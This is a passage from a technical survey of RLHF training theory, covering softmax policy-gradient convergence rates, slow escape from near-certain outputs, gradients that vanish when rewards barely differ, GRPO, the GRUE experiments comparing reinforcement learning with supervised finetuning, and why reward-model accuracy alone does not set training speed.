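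In smaller simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model substantially improved standard training. The same problem may have made collapse more likely in the language-model experiment, because the team froze most of the reward model and refitted only its last layer. Fresh comparisons cover cases that a fixed dataset misses, but they correct the reward model's errors only if it has enough capacity to learn from them.

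## Earlier theory on how fast softmax policies learn

The results on full optimisation do not show how long training takes to get near the optimum. Researchers worked out much of the mathematics of training speed for reinforcement learning in general between 2019 and 2021. They mostly studied tabular policies with exact gradients and no KL penalty, and later analyses of RLHF build on their results.

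### Why expected reward is not concave

For a single prompt, expected reward is the average of the outputs' rewards weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in the probabilities. The softmax makes it nonlinear in the logits. With two outputs whose rewards are 1 and 0, expected reward is the S-shaped curve $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the better output's logit minus the other's. This equals 0.5 at $d=0$ and 0.018 at $d=-4$, which average 0.259, but it is only 0.119 at the midpoint, $d=-2$. A concave function's value at a midpoint is never below the average of its values at the two ends, so expected reward is not concave in the logits.

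Any point where a concave function has zero gradient is a maximum. The S-curve is not concave, and it is almost flat at both ends, with a slope of 0.018 at $d=4$ and $d=-4$. A small gradient can therefore mean that the policy is nearly perfect or that it is nearly as bad as possible. For non-concave functions, standard theory guarantees only that gradient ascent approaches some point where the gradient is zero. Because of this difficulty, the 2025 analysis by Razin and colleagues uses tabular policies whenever it has to prove that training is fast.

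### The Łojasiewicz inequality and the 1/t rate

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that softmax policy gradient converges to the global optimum for tabular policies. They assume exact gradients, a small enough step size, and a starting distribution that includes every situation the policy can face. Expected reward then rises at every step and so approaches a limit, and they prove by contradiction that this limit is the optimum. The proof gives no rate of convergence, but they conjectured that the time needed could grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of situations.

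Mei and colleagues supplied the rate. Let $y^*$ be the best output for a prompt, assumed unique, and let $\delta = r(y^*)-V(\theta)$ be the reward still to be gained. Their key step is a non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality, named after a mathematician who studied how gradients behave near critical points:

$$\|\nabla V(\theta)\| \;\ge\; \pi_\theta(y^*)\,\delta.$$

The proof uses the fact that a vector's length is at least the size of any one of its components. The gradient's component for $y^*$ is the probability of $y^*$ times its advantage, $\pi_\theta(y^*)\,\delta$. Since a softmax never gives an output zero probability, the gradient can be zero only when $\delta$ is zero, so there are no suboptimal local maxima. "Non-uniform" refers to the factor $\pi_\theta(y^*)$, which changes with the policy.

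Under gradient flow, expected reward rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. If $c$ is the smallest probability that the best output has at any time during training, then

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -\|\nabla V\|^2 \le -c^2\delta^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta(t)\le\frac{1}{c^2\,t}.$$

The second formula follows because $1/\delta$ grows at a rate of at least $c^2$. For ordinary gradient ascent with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, the gap after $t$ steps is at most $5/(c^2t)$. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem shows that the best output's probability tends to 1, so $c$ is above zero. Mei and colleagues also prove that the gap eventually stays above $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the best output's lead in reward over the runner-up. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, up to constant factors, and late in training each halving takes roughly as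 many further steps as have already been taken.

The bound is weak when the constant $c$ is small. A policy that starts with equal probabilities on $K$ outputs has $c\ge 1/K$, which gives a bound of $5K^2/t$. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 then takes 5,000 steps for 10 outputs and 50 million for 1,000. From other starting points, $c$ is at most the best output's initial probability, and it can be much lower because that probability can fall during training. A better proof would not remove the dependence on $c$, because the gradient can be tiny even when the gap is large. For example, with three outputs whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4, and a probability of 0.002 on the best one, the gap is almost 1, but the gradient can have a length of only 0.0024.

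Mei and colleagues give a numerical example with three outputs, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. They train from two starting policies, both of which give the worst output a probability of 94%. When the best output starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. When these two probabilities are swapped, the policy takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best output.

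In the slow case, expected reward starts at 0.149, so the two good outputs have similar advantages, 0.851 and 0.751. But the second-best output is five times as probable as the best, so its logit rises 4.4 times as fast. The second-best output soon gains most of the probability that the worst output had, and expected reward approaches 0.9. This reduces the best output's advantage to about 0.1. The best output's logit keeps rising throughout, but its probability falls for a while because an output's probability depends on its logit relative to the others.

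### Slow escape from a near-certain output

Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, call such near-certain suboptimal policies gravity wells. Two outputs are enough to work out how long an escape takes. Suppose the better one has a small probability $p$ and a lead in reward of $\Delta$. The policy gradient formula and the derivative of the softmax give

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2 \approx 2\Delta\,p^2.$$

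One factor of $p$ comes from the policy gradient, which scales each logit's growth by the output's probability. The other comes from the softmax, where raising a logit by a fixed amount increases a small probability in proportion to that probability. If the better output starts with probability $p_0$, it stays rare until about time $1/(2\Delta p_0)$. With $\Delta=0.1$, this is 500 units of training time if $p_0$ is 1%, and 5 million if $p_0$ is one in a million.

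Their general theorem has the same form. For any step size up to 1, even with exact gradients, there are starting policies from which expected reward stays at least $0.9\Delta$ below the optimum for $C/(\Delta p_0)$ steps, where $C$ is a positive constant. In their simulations, the escape time was inversely proportional to the best output's initial probability, and neither large learning rates nor normalised gradients worked well, even on simple problems.

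In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) explain how bad outputs make it harder for the policy to move away from a dominant output. Outputs worse than the dominant one pull the average reward below the dominant output's reward, which gives the dominant output a positive advantage. Because its probability is near 1, its logit then rises at almost the full rate. Their method shrinks the contribution of outputs with negative advantage, most strongly for rare ones, and in its limiting form ignores them. From the slow starting point above, it escapes far sooner than the ordinary gradient.

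Mei and Osband describe their bound on the escape time as logarithmic in the initial ratio between the dominant output's probability and the best one's, but the bound also contains the factor $K/\varepsilon_0$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the total initial probability of all outputs except the dominant one. The theorem requires the best output to hold at least a share $1/K$ of $\varepsilon_0$, so this factor is never smaller than $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the best output's initial probability. The method removes the extra pull towards the dominant output, but the guarantee still allows a very rare output a very long time to grow. They also construct a case with shared parameters in which the method gets stuck at a suboptimal policy. However, a neural network trained on images of digits recovered from bad starting points faster with the method than without it.

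### Long horizons and whole responses

Many reinforcement learning problems involve a sequence of decisions, where an early choice pays off only if later choices are good. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, and the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove that some problems with $|\mathcal{S}|$ situations and step size $\eta$ need at least

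$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The effective horizon sits in an exponent of an exponent. The bound holds with exact gradients, a policy that starts with equal probabilities, and at most three actions in each situation, so neither sampling noise nor a bad start is to blame.

The construction is a chain of states in which the policy learns the right action in one state only after learning it in earlier states. Until then, the policy drifts towards a wrong action in that state, and it must later reverse that drift. Each main state's learning time is at least of the order of the 1.5th power of the time for the main state two places earlier. Leaving constants aside, if one main state takes 1,000 steps, those two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million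 and 13 billion steps.

Agarwal and colleagues have a related result for policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. On a chain of about $H$ states with a reward only at the far end, if the action that leads toward the reward has a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$, which is about $10^{-12}$ for $H=100$.

Neither chain result transfers directly to RLHF. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, treat a whole response as one action, which makes the horizon one, and note that the rewards are not sparse. They also think wells around near-certain outputs are unlikely to be a problem, since language models rarely put almost all their probability on one response. However, their theorem covers any case in which rewards differ too little under the policy, and near-certainty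 is only one such case.

Long responses remain hard to learn even when each response counts as one action, because the initial probability of a particular response shrinks with its length. If a model picks each token of a particular 200-token answer with probability 0.9, it writes the whole answer about once in 1.4 billion attempts, and the bounds above depend on this probability. This may be less of an obstacle in practice, since many differently worded answers may be equally good. With $n$ optimal outputs, the factor in the Łojasiewicz inequality becomes their total probability divided by $\sqrt n$. Developers also do not need the best possible answer, so the later theory of RLHF measures the time to a fixed rise in reward.

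The results for a single prompt carry over to tabular policies in RLHF, because every prompt has its own logits. In a neural network, the prompts share parameters, so the $1/t$ guarantee no longer follows.

### Entropy regularisation and natural policy gradient

There are two theoretical remedies for slow convergence. One is entropy regularisation, which adds $\tau H(\pi)$ to the expected reward, where $H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ is largest when all outputs are equally likely. Without this term, the optimum puts all the probability on one output, which a softmax can only approach by letting logits grow without limit. The entropy term makes the optimal logits finite, equal to $r(y)/\tau$ up to an additive constant.

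Mei and colleagues show that each step multiplies the distance to these logits by at most $1-\tau\eta\min_y\pi_\theta(y)$. The gap in the regularised objective then falls exponentially, which optimisation theorists call a linear rate. However, the entropy term biases the optimum. For the three outputs above and $\tau=0.1$, the best output gets only 73% of the probability. Switching the entropy term off later can remove the bias, but the guaranteed bound on the length of the first phase is of order $e^{1/\tau}$ steps, or about 22,000 here.

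The rate is useless for language models because it depends on the probability of the least likely output. With $10^{51}$ possible outputs, that probability is at most $10^{-51}$, so the guaranteed progress per step is tiny. The entropy term can also make a policy that writes random strings score higher than one that always writes the best answer. A uniform distribution over $10^{51}$ outputs has an entropy of about 117, so with rewards between 0 and 1, this happens for any $\tau$ above 0.009.

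The KL penalty in RLHF avoids the second problem. It amounts to entropy regularisation with a modified reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r+\lambda\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]+\lambda H(\pi).$$

For strings that the initial policy would almost never write, the $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ term now offsets the gain from the entropy term. Convergence is still linear, but the rate still depends on the least likely output. In practice, Razin and colleagues found that entropy regularisation, higher learning rates and adjusting the softmax temperature were all inadequate against vanishing gradients in language models.

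Natural policy gradient changes the update instead of the objective. It multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much each parameter change affects the output distribution. For a tabular policy, this cancels the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$, so each logit moves in proportion to its output's advantage, no matter how rare that output is. In the two-output example, the log-odds rise at the constant rate $\Delta$. With $\Delta=0.1$, an output that starts at one in a million reaches even odds after 138 units of time instead of about 5 million. Agarwal and colleagues prove that $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps bring the gap below $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of situations or actions.

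The first obstacle is the size of the Fisher matrix, which has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) objects that this kind of correction requires heavy computation and scales poorly. The second obstacle is sampling. When a policy learns only from its own samples, natural policy gradient divides each sampled reward by the output's probability to keep the estimate unbiased. A mediocre output that happens to come up early gets a large boost, which makes it likelier to come up again. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with positive rewards, the policy has a positive probability of settling on any output, including the worst. The plain softmax gradient converges to the optimum in probability under the same conditions, so natural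 policy gradient is less reliable with samples, although it is faster with exact gradients.

PPO lacks natural policy gradient's remedy for slow learning in softmax policies, although it is often presented as a practical form of that method. Razin and colleagues show that PPO's expected gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each iteration and stays close to it while the policy has changed little.

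### Replacing the softmax

If the softmax causes the slowness, another way of turning logits into probabilities might avoid it. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* proposes the escort transform, which makes each probability proportional to $|\theta_y|^k$. The factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ in the gradient becomes $\pi_\theta(y)^{1-1/k}$, which equals 1 when $k=1$. Labbi and colleagues note that the transform's guarantees rely on growing step sizes and do not extend to sampled gradients.

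Their proposal, the f-softargmax, picks the distribution that maximises the average logit minus a divergence from a reference policy. With the KL divergence, this is the ordinary softmax. Tsallis divergences with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 give probabilities that fall as a power of the logit rather than exponentially. For $\alpha=0.1$, an output whose logit is 10 below the normalising level keeps 7.7% of its reference probability, compared with 0.005% under a softmax. Labbi and colleagues regularise with the same divergence and prove that the number of samples needed to get near the best unregularised reward grows polynomially in the problem's parameters. Their corresponding bound for softmax with entropy is exponential. The polynomial result covers sampled gradients, applies to the final policy and doesn't require a Fisher matrix.

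Exponential slowness is therefore not inherent in following a reward gradient, since a different parameterisation avoids it. But this result would be hard to apply to language models. The theorem is for tabular policies, and a bound polynomial in the number of actions is still astronomical when every possible response is an action. Applying the idea token by token would bring back long horizons, and developers would have to replace the softmax they used in pretraining.

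## Why the training signal vanishes when rewards barely differ

Gravity wells are one case of a more general problem. In their 2023 paper on vanishing gradients, Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the policy's likely outputs all receive nearly the same reward, whether high or low. The theorem applies to policy-gradient training with any reward function, including in RLHF.

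### The bound for a tabular policy

For a tabular policy, the result follows in three lines from the policy gradient formula. The derivative of expected reward $V$ with respect to an output's logit is the output's probability times its advantage. For one prompt, the squared length of the gradient is therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
\|\nabla V(\theta)\|^2 &= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-V(\theta)\big)^2\\
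&\le \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y)-V(\theta)\big)^2\\
&= \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because squaring a probability cannot make it larger, and the third is the definition of reward variance. The gradient is therefore never longer than the standard deviation of the reward. In the earlier example with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, the gradient has length 0.147 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

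The bound does not depend on expected reward. Suppose half of a policy's outputs score −0.91 and half score −0.89, except for one output that scores 1 and has a probability of one in a million. Expected reward could rise by almost 1.9, but the standard deviation is about 0.01, so the gradient's norm is at most about 0.01. Adding the same constant to every reward would change the expected reward but not the gradient, because the gradient depends only on how rewards differ from their average.

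A large variance does not guarantee a large gradient. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over a million outputs, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 but the gradient has length 0.0005. *MMR1* (2025), which concerns models that reason about images and text, proves that a gradient step raises the expected reward by at least an amount proportional to the reward variance. The proof assumes that the gradient's squared length is at least a constant $c_{\min}$ times the variance. In the example above, that constant is one in a million. It can be much larger in a neural network, because the outputs share parameters and many good answers with something in common push those parameters in the same direction.

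### The general theorem

For a language model that writes one token at a time, with rewards between −1 and 1, Razin and colleagues prove that

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\;\mathrm{Std}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}.$$

Here $V(x;\theta)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, and $L$ is the output length in tokens. Length matters because the log-probability of an output is a sum of $L$ terms, one per token, and each contributes to the gradient. The factor $\gamma$ bounds the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, and so limits how far the logits can move, at any position in any output, when the parameters change slightly.

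The proof splits the outputs by whether their reward is within $c$ of the average. The standard deviation of the reward is $s$.

- Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of outputs further away than $c$ to $s^2/c^2$. Their rewards differ from the average by at most 2, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma s^2/c^2$ to the length of the gradient.
- The remaining outputs can be numerous, but their rewards are all within $c$ of the average, and they contribute at most $2L\gamma c$.

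A smaller $c$ tightens the second bound and loosens the first. Choosing $c=s^{2/3}$ makes the two contributions $4L\gamma s^{2/3}$ and $2L\gamma s^{2/3}$, which add up to the stated bound.

The exponent 2/3 comes from this method of proof, and a shorter argument improves it to 1. The gradient is the average of each output's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. The gradient of the log-probability has length at most $2L\gamma$, and the average size of the advantage is at most $s$, so the whole gradient has length at most $2L\gamma s$. The difference matters when rewards are very close together. For $s=0.001$, the published bound is $0.06L\gamma$ and the shorter argument gives $0.002L\gamma$. Both bounds show that for a given model the gradient must shrink towards zero as the rewards get closer together, but they can't be used to predict the length of a real network's gradient,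 because $\gamma$ is hard to calculate and the worst case is rarely typical.

If one output has probability 0.9999, as in a gravity well, the standard deviation of the reward is at most 0.02, even when every other output has the opposite extreme reward. But a policy can also be very uncertain and have almost no gradient, as when a model answers a question in millions of different ways that are all equally wrong.

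### Adam, PPO and GRPO

Developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. This doesn't correct differences between prompts in a batch, because Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch. If one prompt contributes a gradient of length 1 and another a gradient of length 0.001, the first still has a thousand times as much influence on the update. Adam can help when every prompt's gradient is equally small, but in sampled training it then also magnifies the sampling noise.

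PPO's clipping removes the gradient of an output once its probability has risen or fallen by more than a fraction $\delta$ in the direction that its advantage favours. Let $\bar\theta$ be the parameters at the start of a PPO iteration and TV the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. Razin and colleagues prove that

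$$\|\nabla V_{\mathrm{PPO}}(x;\theta)\| \le 6L\gamma\left(s^{2/3}+\frac{2}{\delta}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\bar\theta}\big)\right).$$

The distance is zero at the start of each iteration, so the original bound applies. The bound loosens quickly after that. With $\delta=0.2$, moving 1% of the policy's probability adds 0.1 to the term in brackets, as much as a standard deviation of 0.03 would. A similar bound without the factor $1/\delta$ holds for the less common version of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping.

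The 2023 theorem leaves out the KL penalty towards the initial policy. Razin and colleagues added it in their 2025 paper by subtracting the penalty from each output's reward. The bound then depends on the standard deviation of this penalised reward, again to the power 2/3. The penalty does not affect the first training step, so it cannot get training started on a prompt whose rewards barely differ. Once the policy has moved, the penalised reward may vary, but the penalty's gradient points back towards the initial policy. At the maximiser from the analysis of full optimisation, the penalised reward is the same for every output, so the gradient is zero.

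For GRPO, *ExTra* (2026) proves that a group with identical rewards contributes zero gradient, apart from any KL penalty. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) explains that rewards are often identical when a program marks each answer right or wrong. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, all $G$ answers in a group get the same mark with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of 16, this is about 19% when $p$ is 10%, and 85% when $p$ is 1%.

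Larger groups would make such ties rarer, but the expected gradient would still be small. With rewards of 1 and 0, the ordinary policy gradient is

$$p(1-p)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid \text{correct}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid \text{incorrect}\big]\Big).$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which changes the factor in front of the gradient from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At $p=1\%$, the factor rises from 0.0099 to 0.0995, making the gradient about ten times as long. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that the normalised gradient still vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, provided that the gradient of each token's log-probability is bounded. They also trained five models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on questions chosen by the predicted standard deviation of each question's rewards. All five reached higher accuracy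 on a large set of mathematics problems than with standard GRPO.

### Why supervised finetuning does not stall in the same way

Supervised finetuning raises the log-probability of a given answer $y^*$. For a tabular policy, the derivative of this log-probability with respect to the answer's logit is $1-\pi_\theta(y^*)$. If the answer has a probability of one in a million, this derivative is almost 1, while the policy gradient's derivative is one millionth of the advantage. The supervised gradient is therefore large when the model is unlikely to produce the desired answer, but someone has to supply that answer.

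A small gradient at the start does not yet prove that training is slow, because the gradient could grow quickly once the policy begins to move. Razin and colleagues ruled this out in 2023 for a simple model, and their 2025 paper bounds training time for RLHF itself. The simple model is a linear classifier trained by gradient flow on examples whose feature vectors are at right angles, so that learning one example does not affect another. The correct label has reward 1 and every other label −1. At the start the model misclassifies an example and gives all its wrong labels the same probability. If $s$ is the initial standard deviation of the reward for that example, the times until the correct label becomes the most likely are

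$$t_{\mathrm{RL}}=\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{s^2}\right),\qquad t_{\mathrm{SFT}}=O\!\left(\log\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

The first is a lower bound for reinforcement learning and the second is an upper bound for supervised finetuning, both up to constants. With two labels and one training example, the exact formulas in the proof give the following times.

| Initial probability of the correct label | Initial standard deviation | Reinforcement learning | Supervised finetuning |
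|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.063 | 253 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 250,007 | 7.4 |

In this model the rewards vary little only because the correct label is improbable, and $s^2$ is about four times that label's probability. The lower bound therefore grows in the same way as the escape time from a gravity well, as Razin and colleagues note. Their contribution is to express the time in terms of the reward's standard deviation, which developers can estimate by sampling, and to compare it with supervised finetuning.

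### Evidence from the GRUE benchmark

To find out how common the problem was in practice, the team used GRUE, a 2023 benchmark of text-generation tasks by Ramamurthy and colleagues. They trained two small models from 2019, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven datasets with PPO and Adam. In six of the datasets, the reward measured overlap with a reference text. In the seventh, IMDB, the model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier provided the reward. For each of 5,000 training prompts per dataset, the team estimated the mean and standard deviation of the reward from ten outputs.

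The datasets NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen contained many prompts whose rewards had a low average and almost no variation. NarrativeQA consists of questions about stories, and ToTTo asks for a one-sentence description of a table. Neither looks much like ordinary web text. The pretrained model often continued the input instead of doing the task, and all such continuations score about equally badly.

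The average rewards on the training prompts, over five runs, show where reinforcement learning fell behind. The rewards use different scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | Pretrained model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
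| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| IWSLT 2017 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| DailyDialog | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

Reinforcement learning did not improve the model on NarrativeQA. It did slightly better than supervised finetuning on the last three datasets, so the method and its settings were not generally at fault. Across the seven datasets, reinforcement learning did worse relative to supervised finetuning when more prompts had a low reward standard deviation.

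The same pattern appeared among the prompts within a dataset. Razin and colleagues correlated the initial standard deviation of each prompt's reward with how much its average reward changed during training. For reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.48 on NarrativeQA, 0.46 on ToTTo and 0.72 on IMDB. For supervised finetuning, it was 0.05, 0.16 and 0.72. On the first two datasets, reinforcement learning mostly changed the average rewards of prompts whose rewards already varied, while supervised finetuning changed those of both kinds of prompt. The correlations matched on IMDB because most of the low-variation prompts there already had high rewards and little room to improve.

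### Tests with exact gradients

Insufficient exploration could also explain these correlations. A language model has so many possible outputs that a batch of samples may contain no good ones, which makes the gradient estimate poor. If that were the cause, more sampling would fix it. To separate the two explanations, the team built tasks with so few outputs that they could calculate the gradient exactly.

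They used three classification datasets: MNIST (images of digits), CIFAR10 (small photographs) and STS-B (pairs of sentences graded for similarity, with the grades rounded to six values). They first trained a network to give roughly equal probability to several labels for each example, five for the images and three for the sentence pairs. They then set one label per example as correct, with a reward of 1, and gave every other label a reward of −1. For 90% of the examples, the correct label was among those the network had been trained to predict, so the rewards varied across the likely labels. For the other 10%, it was not, so nearly all the probability lay on labels with a reward of −1.

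Reinforcement learning soon reached a high reward on the first kind of example but not on the second, even after 5,000 passes over the data. Supervised finetuning quickly reached the maximum on both. Plain stochastic gradient descent did even worse than Adam, and other learning rates made no noticeable difference. Training stalled in the same way when wrong labels earned a reward of 0.5, which gave the second kind of example a fairly high expected reward from the start.

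The experiments had no sampling noise, so it cannot explain these failures. However, they do not separate the effect of low reward variation from that of the correct label's low probability, because the design always produced both together. In either case, developers who draw more samples only get a more accurate estimate of a gradient that is close to zero.

### Remedies

The team tried three common adjustments on NarrativeQA, each at three settings, and compared them with a first phase of supervised finetuning.

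| Method | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| Default reinforcement learning | 0.101 |
| Learning rate raised 10, 100 or 1,000 times | 0.012 to 0.053 |
| Temperature raised from 1 to 1.5, 2 or 2.5 | 0.044 to 0.077 |
| Entropy bonus of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.011 to 0.080 |
| Supervised finetuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate enlarges every prompt's contribution by the same factor, so prompts with weak gradients remain negligible compared with the others. A higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, or an entropy bonus can produce a gradient where there was none. But there are so many possible outputs that most of the newly likely ones are also bad. None of the three adjustments improved the training reward on ToTTo or CommonGen, whereas supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning raised it from 0.095 to 0.342 on ToTTo and from 0.164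 to 0.265 on CommonGen.

Most of the gain on NarrativeQA came from the supervised phase, which reached 0.493 without any reinforcement learning. An experiment with a shortened supervised phase gives better evidence that finetuning also restores the gradient. The team finetuned on only 1% of the labelled inputs, for 40% of the usual number of steps. The resulting model scored noticeably lower than the fully finetuned one, but far fewer prompts had a near-zero reward standard deviation than before finetuning. Reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full phase. A few demonstrations were enough to get the model to attempt the task, and its outputs then differed enough in reward for the policy gradient to work.

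Later work on agents fits this account. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) trained models to prefer standard software tools to riskier ones. Reinforcement learning from the raw pretrained model was unstable and failed, because the model had trouble even writing valid tool calls. After supervised finetuning, the reward rose steadily. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise calls supervised finetuning essential when a model cannot produce enough good samples, but warns that it may generalise less well than reinforcement learning.

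More supervised finetuning is not always better. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models for screen navigation after one to five epochs of supervised finetuning. The model with one epoch had a lower reward at first but learned faster and ended with the highest. This may be because longer finetuning makes a policy more certain of its outputs, which reduces the variation in reward. Changing the reward model or the choice of prompts can also strengthen the signal.

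None of the 2023 experiments used a reward model learned from human feedback, so their results may not carry over to RLHF. The outputs of an untrained model can all have almost equally low overlap with a reference text, while a learned reward model might still score the slightly better ones higher. It might also give nearly equal scores to outputs that people would find clearly different. The theorem applies in both cases, but how often the gradient vanishes in RLHF depends on the reward model. Razin and colleagues left that question to later work.

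## Why accuracy alone does not determine how well a reward model teaches

Razin and colleagues (2025) treat the reward model in RLHF as a teacher and judge it by how long the policy must train to raise expected ground truth reward by a fixed amount. Ranking accuracy alone does not determine this time, because it does not measure the size of the gaps between scores.

### A lower bound on training time

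Let $g$ be a desired rise in expected reward on some prompt, and $t_g$ the time at which gradient flow first achieves it. Let $\bar v$ be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. For any language model that picks its tokens through a softmax, with rewards between −1 and 1, Razin and colleagues prove that

$$t_g \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{\,1-e^{-g/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\,\}}{8L^2J^2}\;\cdot\;\bar v^{\,-1/3}.$$

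Here $L$ is the maximum output length in tokens, and $J$ is the largest norm that the logits' Jacobian reaches before $t_g$. The KL coefficient $\lambda$ hardly matters. Since $g$ cannot exceed 2, the term containing $\lambda$ is the smaller one only if $\lambda$ is above 10, and the experiments below use 0.05.

The bound holds whether $g$ measures proxy reward, ground truth reward or any other reward, even on prompts outside the training set, because the proof limits how far the parameters can move. If the parameters hardly move, the policy produces nearly the same outputs as before, so no average over those outputs can change much.

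A small initial gradient does not prove that training will be slow. For example, if gradient ascent on the objective $\theta^2/2$ starts at $\theta=0.000001$, the initial gradient is one millionth. But the gradient equals $\theta$, so both grow exponentially, and $\theta$ reaches 1 after about 14 units of time. The gradient can grow this quickly because the objective's second derivative is 1 everywhere. To rule this out for RLHF, Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives of the objective vanish together with the gradient when reward variance is low.

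They do this by tracking the variance during training. It changes only as fast as the policy's probabilities change, and these change slowly when the gradient is small. Let $v$ be the average variance of the reward after subtracting the KL penalty, which at the start equals $\bar v$. The bound on the gradient from their 2023 paper then gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt} \le 24L^2J^2\,v^{4/3}.$$

If the right-hand side were proportional to $v$, the variance could grow exponentially and would need only logarithmic time to grow from a tiny starting value, as in the example with $\theta^2/2$. The extra factor $v^{1/3}$ prevents this, and integrating the inequality shows that a variance that starts small must stay small for a time of order $\bar v^{-1/3}$. The KL penalty adds a negative term to $dv/dt$, so it cannot speed up this growth.

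Cutting the reward variance to a thousandth raises the bound only tenfold, because the bound scales with the variance to the power −1/3. For tabular policies, the paper's exponent improves to −1/2, which raises the factor from 10 to about 32. Using the sharper gradient bound $2LJs$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward, in the same proof also gives −1/2 for all softmax language models.

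The bound's constants are too loose to predict a real training time. For outputs of up to 512 tokens, $8L^2$ is about 2.1 million, so the guaranteed minimum training time is tiny unless the variance is extremely low. $J$ could also grow during training, which would weaken the bound. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue from their experiments that such growth does not make up for low reward variance in practice.

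### A perfect ranking with almost no signal

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still train a policy slowly. In a small example, a prompt has four possible outputs and the policy is tabular. One reward model, the flat model, gives outputs A, B and C nearly the same score. The other, the swapped model, ranks B above C.

| Output | Initial probability | Ground truth reward | Flat model | Swapped model |
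|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | about 0.000001 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The flat model orders all six pairs correctly, and the swapped model gets one wrong. To find how fast each raises ground truth reward, note that training raises the logit of output $y$ at a rate of $\pi(y)A_{\mathrm P}(y)$, where $A_{\mathrm P}$ is the advantage under the proxy reward. Each unit of increase in that logit changes expected ground truth reward $V_{\mathrm G}$ by $\pi(y)A_{\mathrm G}(y)$, where $A_{\mathrm G}$ is the advantage under the ground truth. Without a KL penalty,

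$$\frac{dV_{\mathrm G}}{dt}=\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,A_{\mathrm P}(y)\,A_{\mathrm G}(y).$$

Expected ground truth reward starts at 0.25, so the ground truth advantages of A, B and C are −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Under the flat model, their advantages are −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, and the sum is $0.0009+0.000225+0.000225=0.00135$. Under the swapped model, they are −0.35, 0.65 and 0.15, and the sum is 0.047. The times in the last column come from solving the gradient-flow equations numerically.

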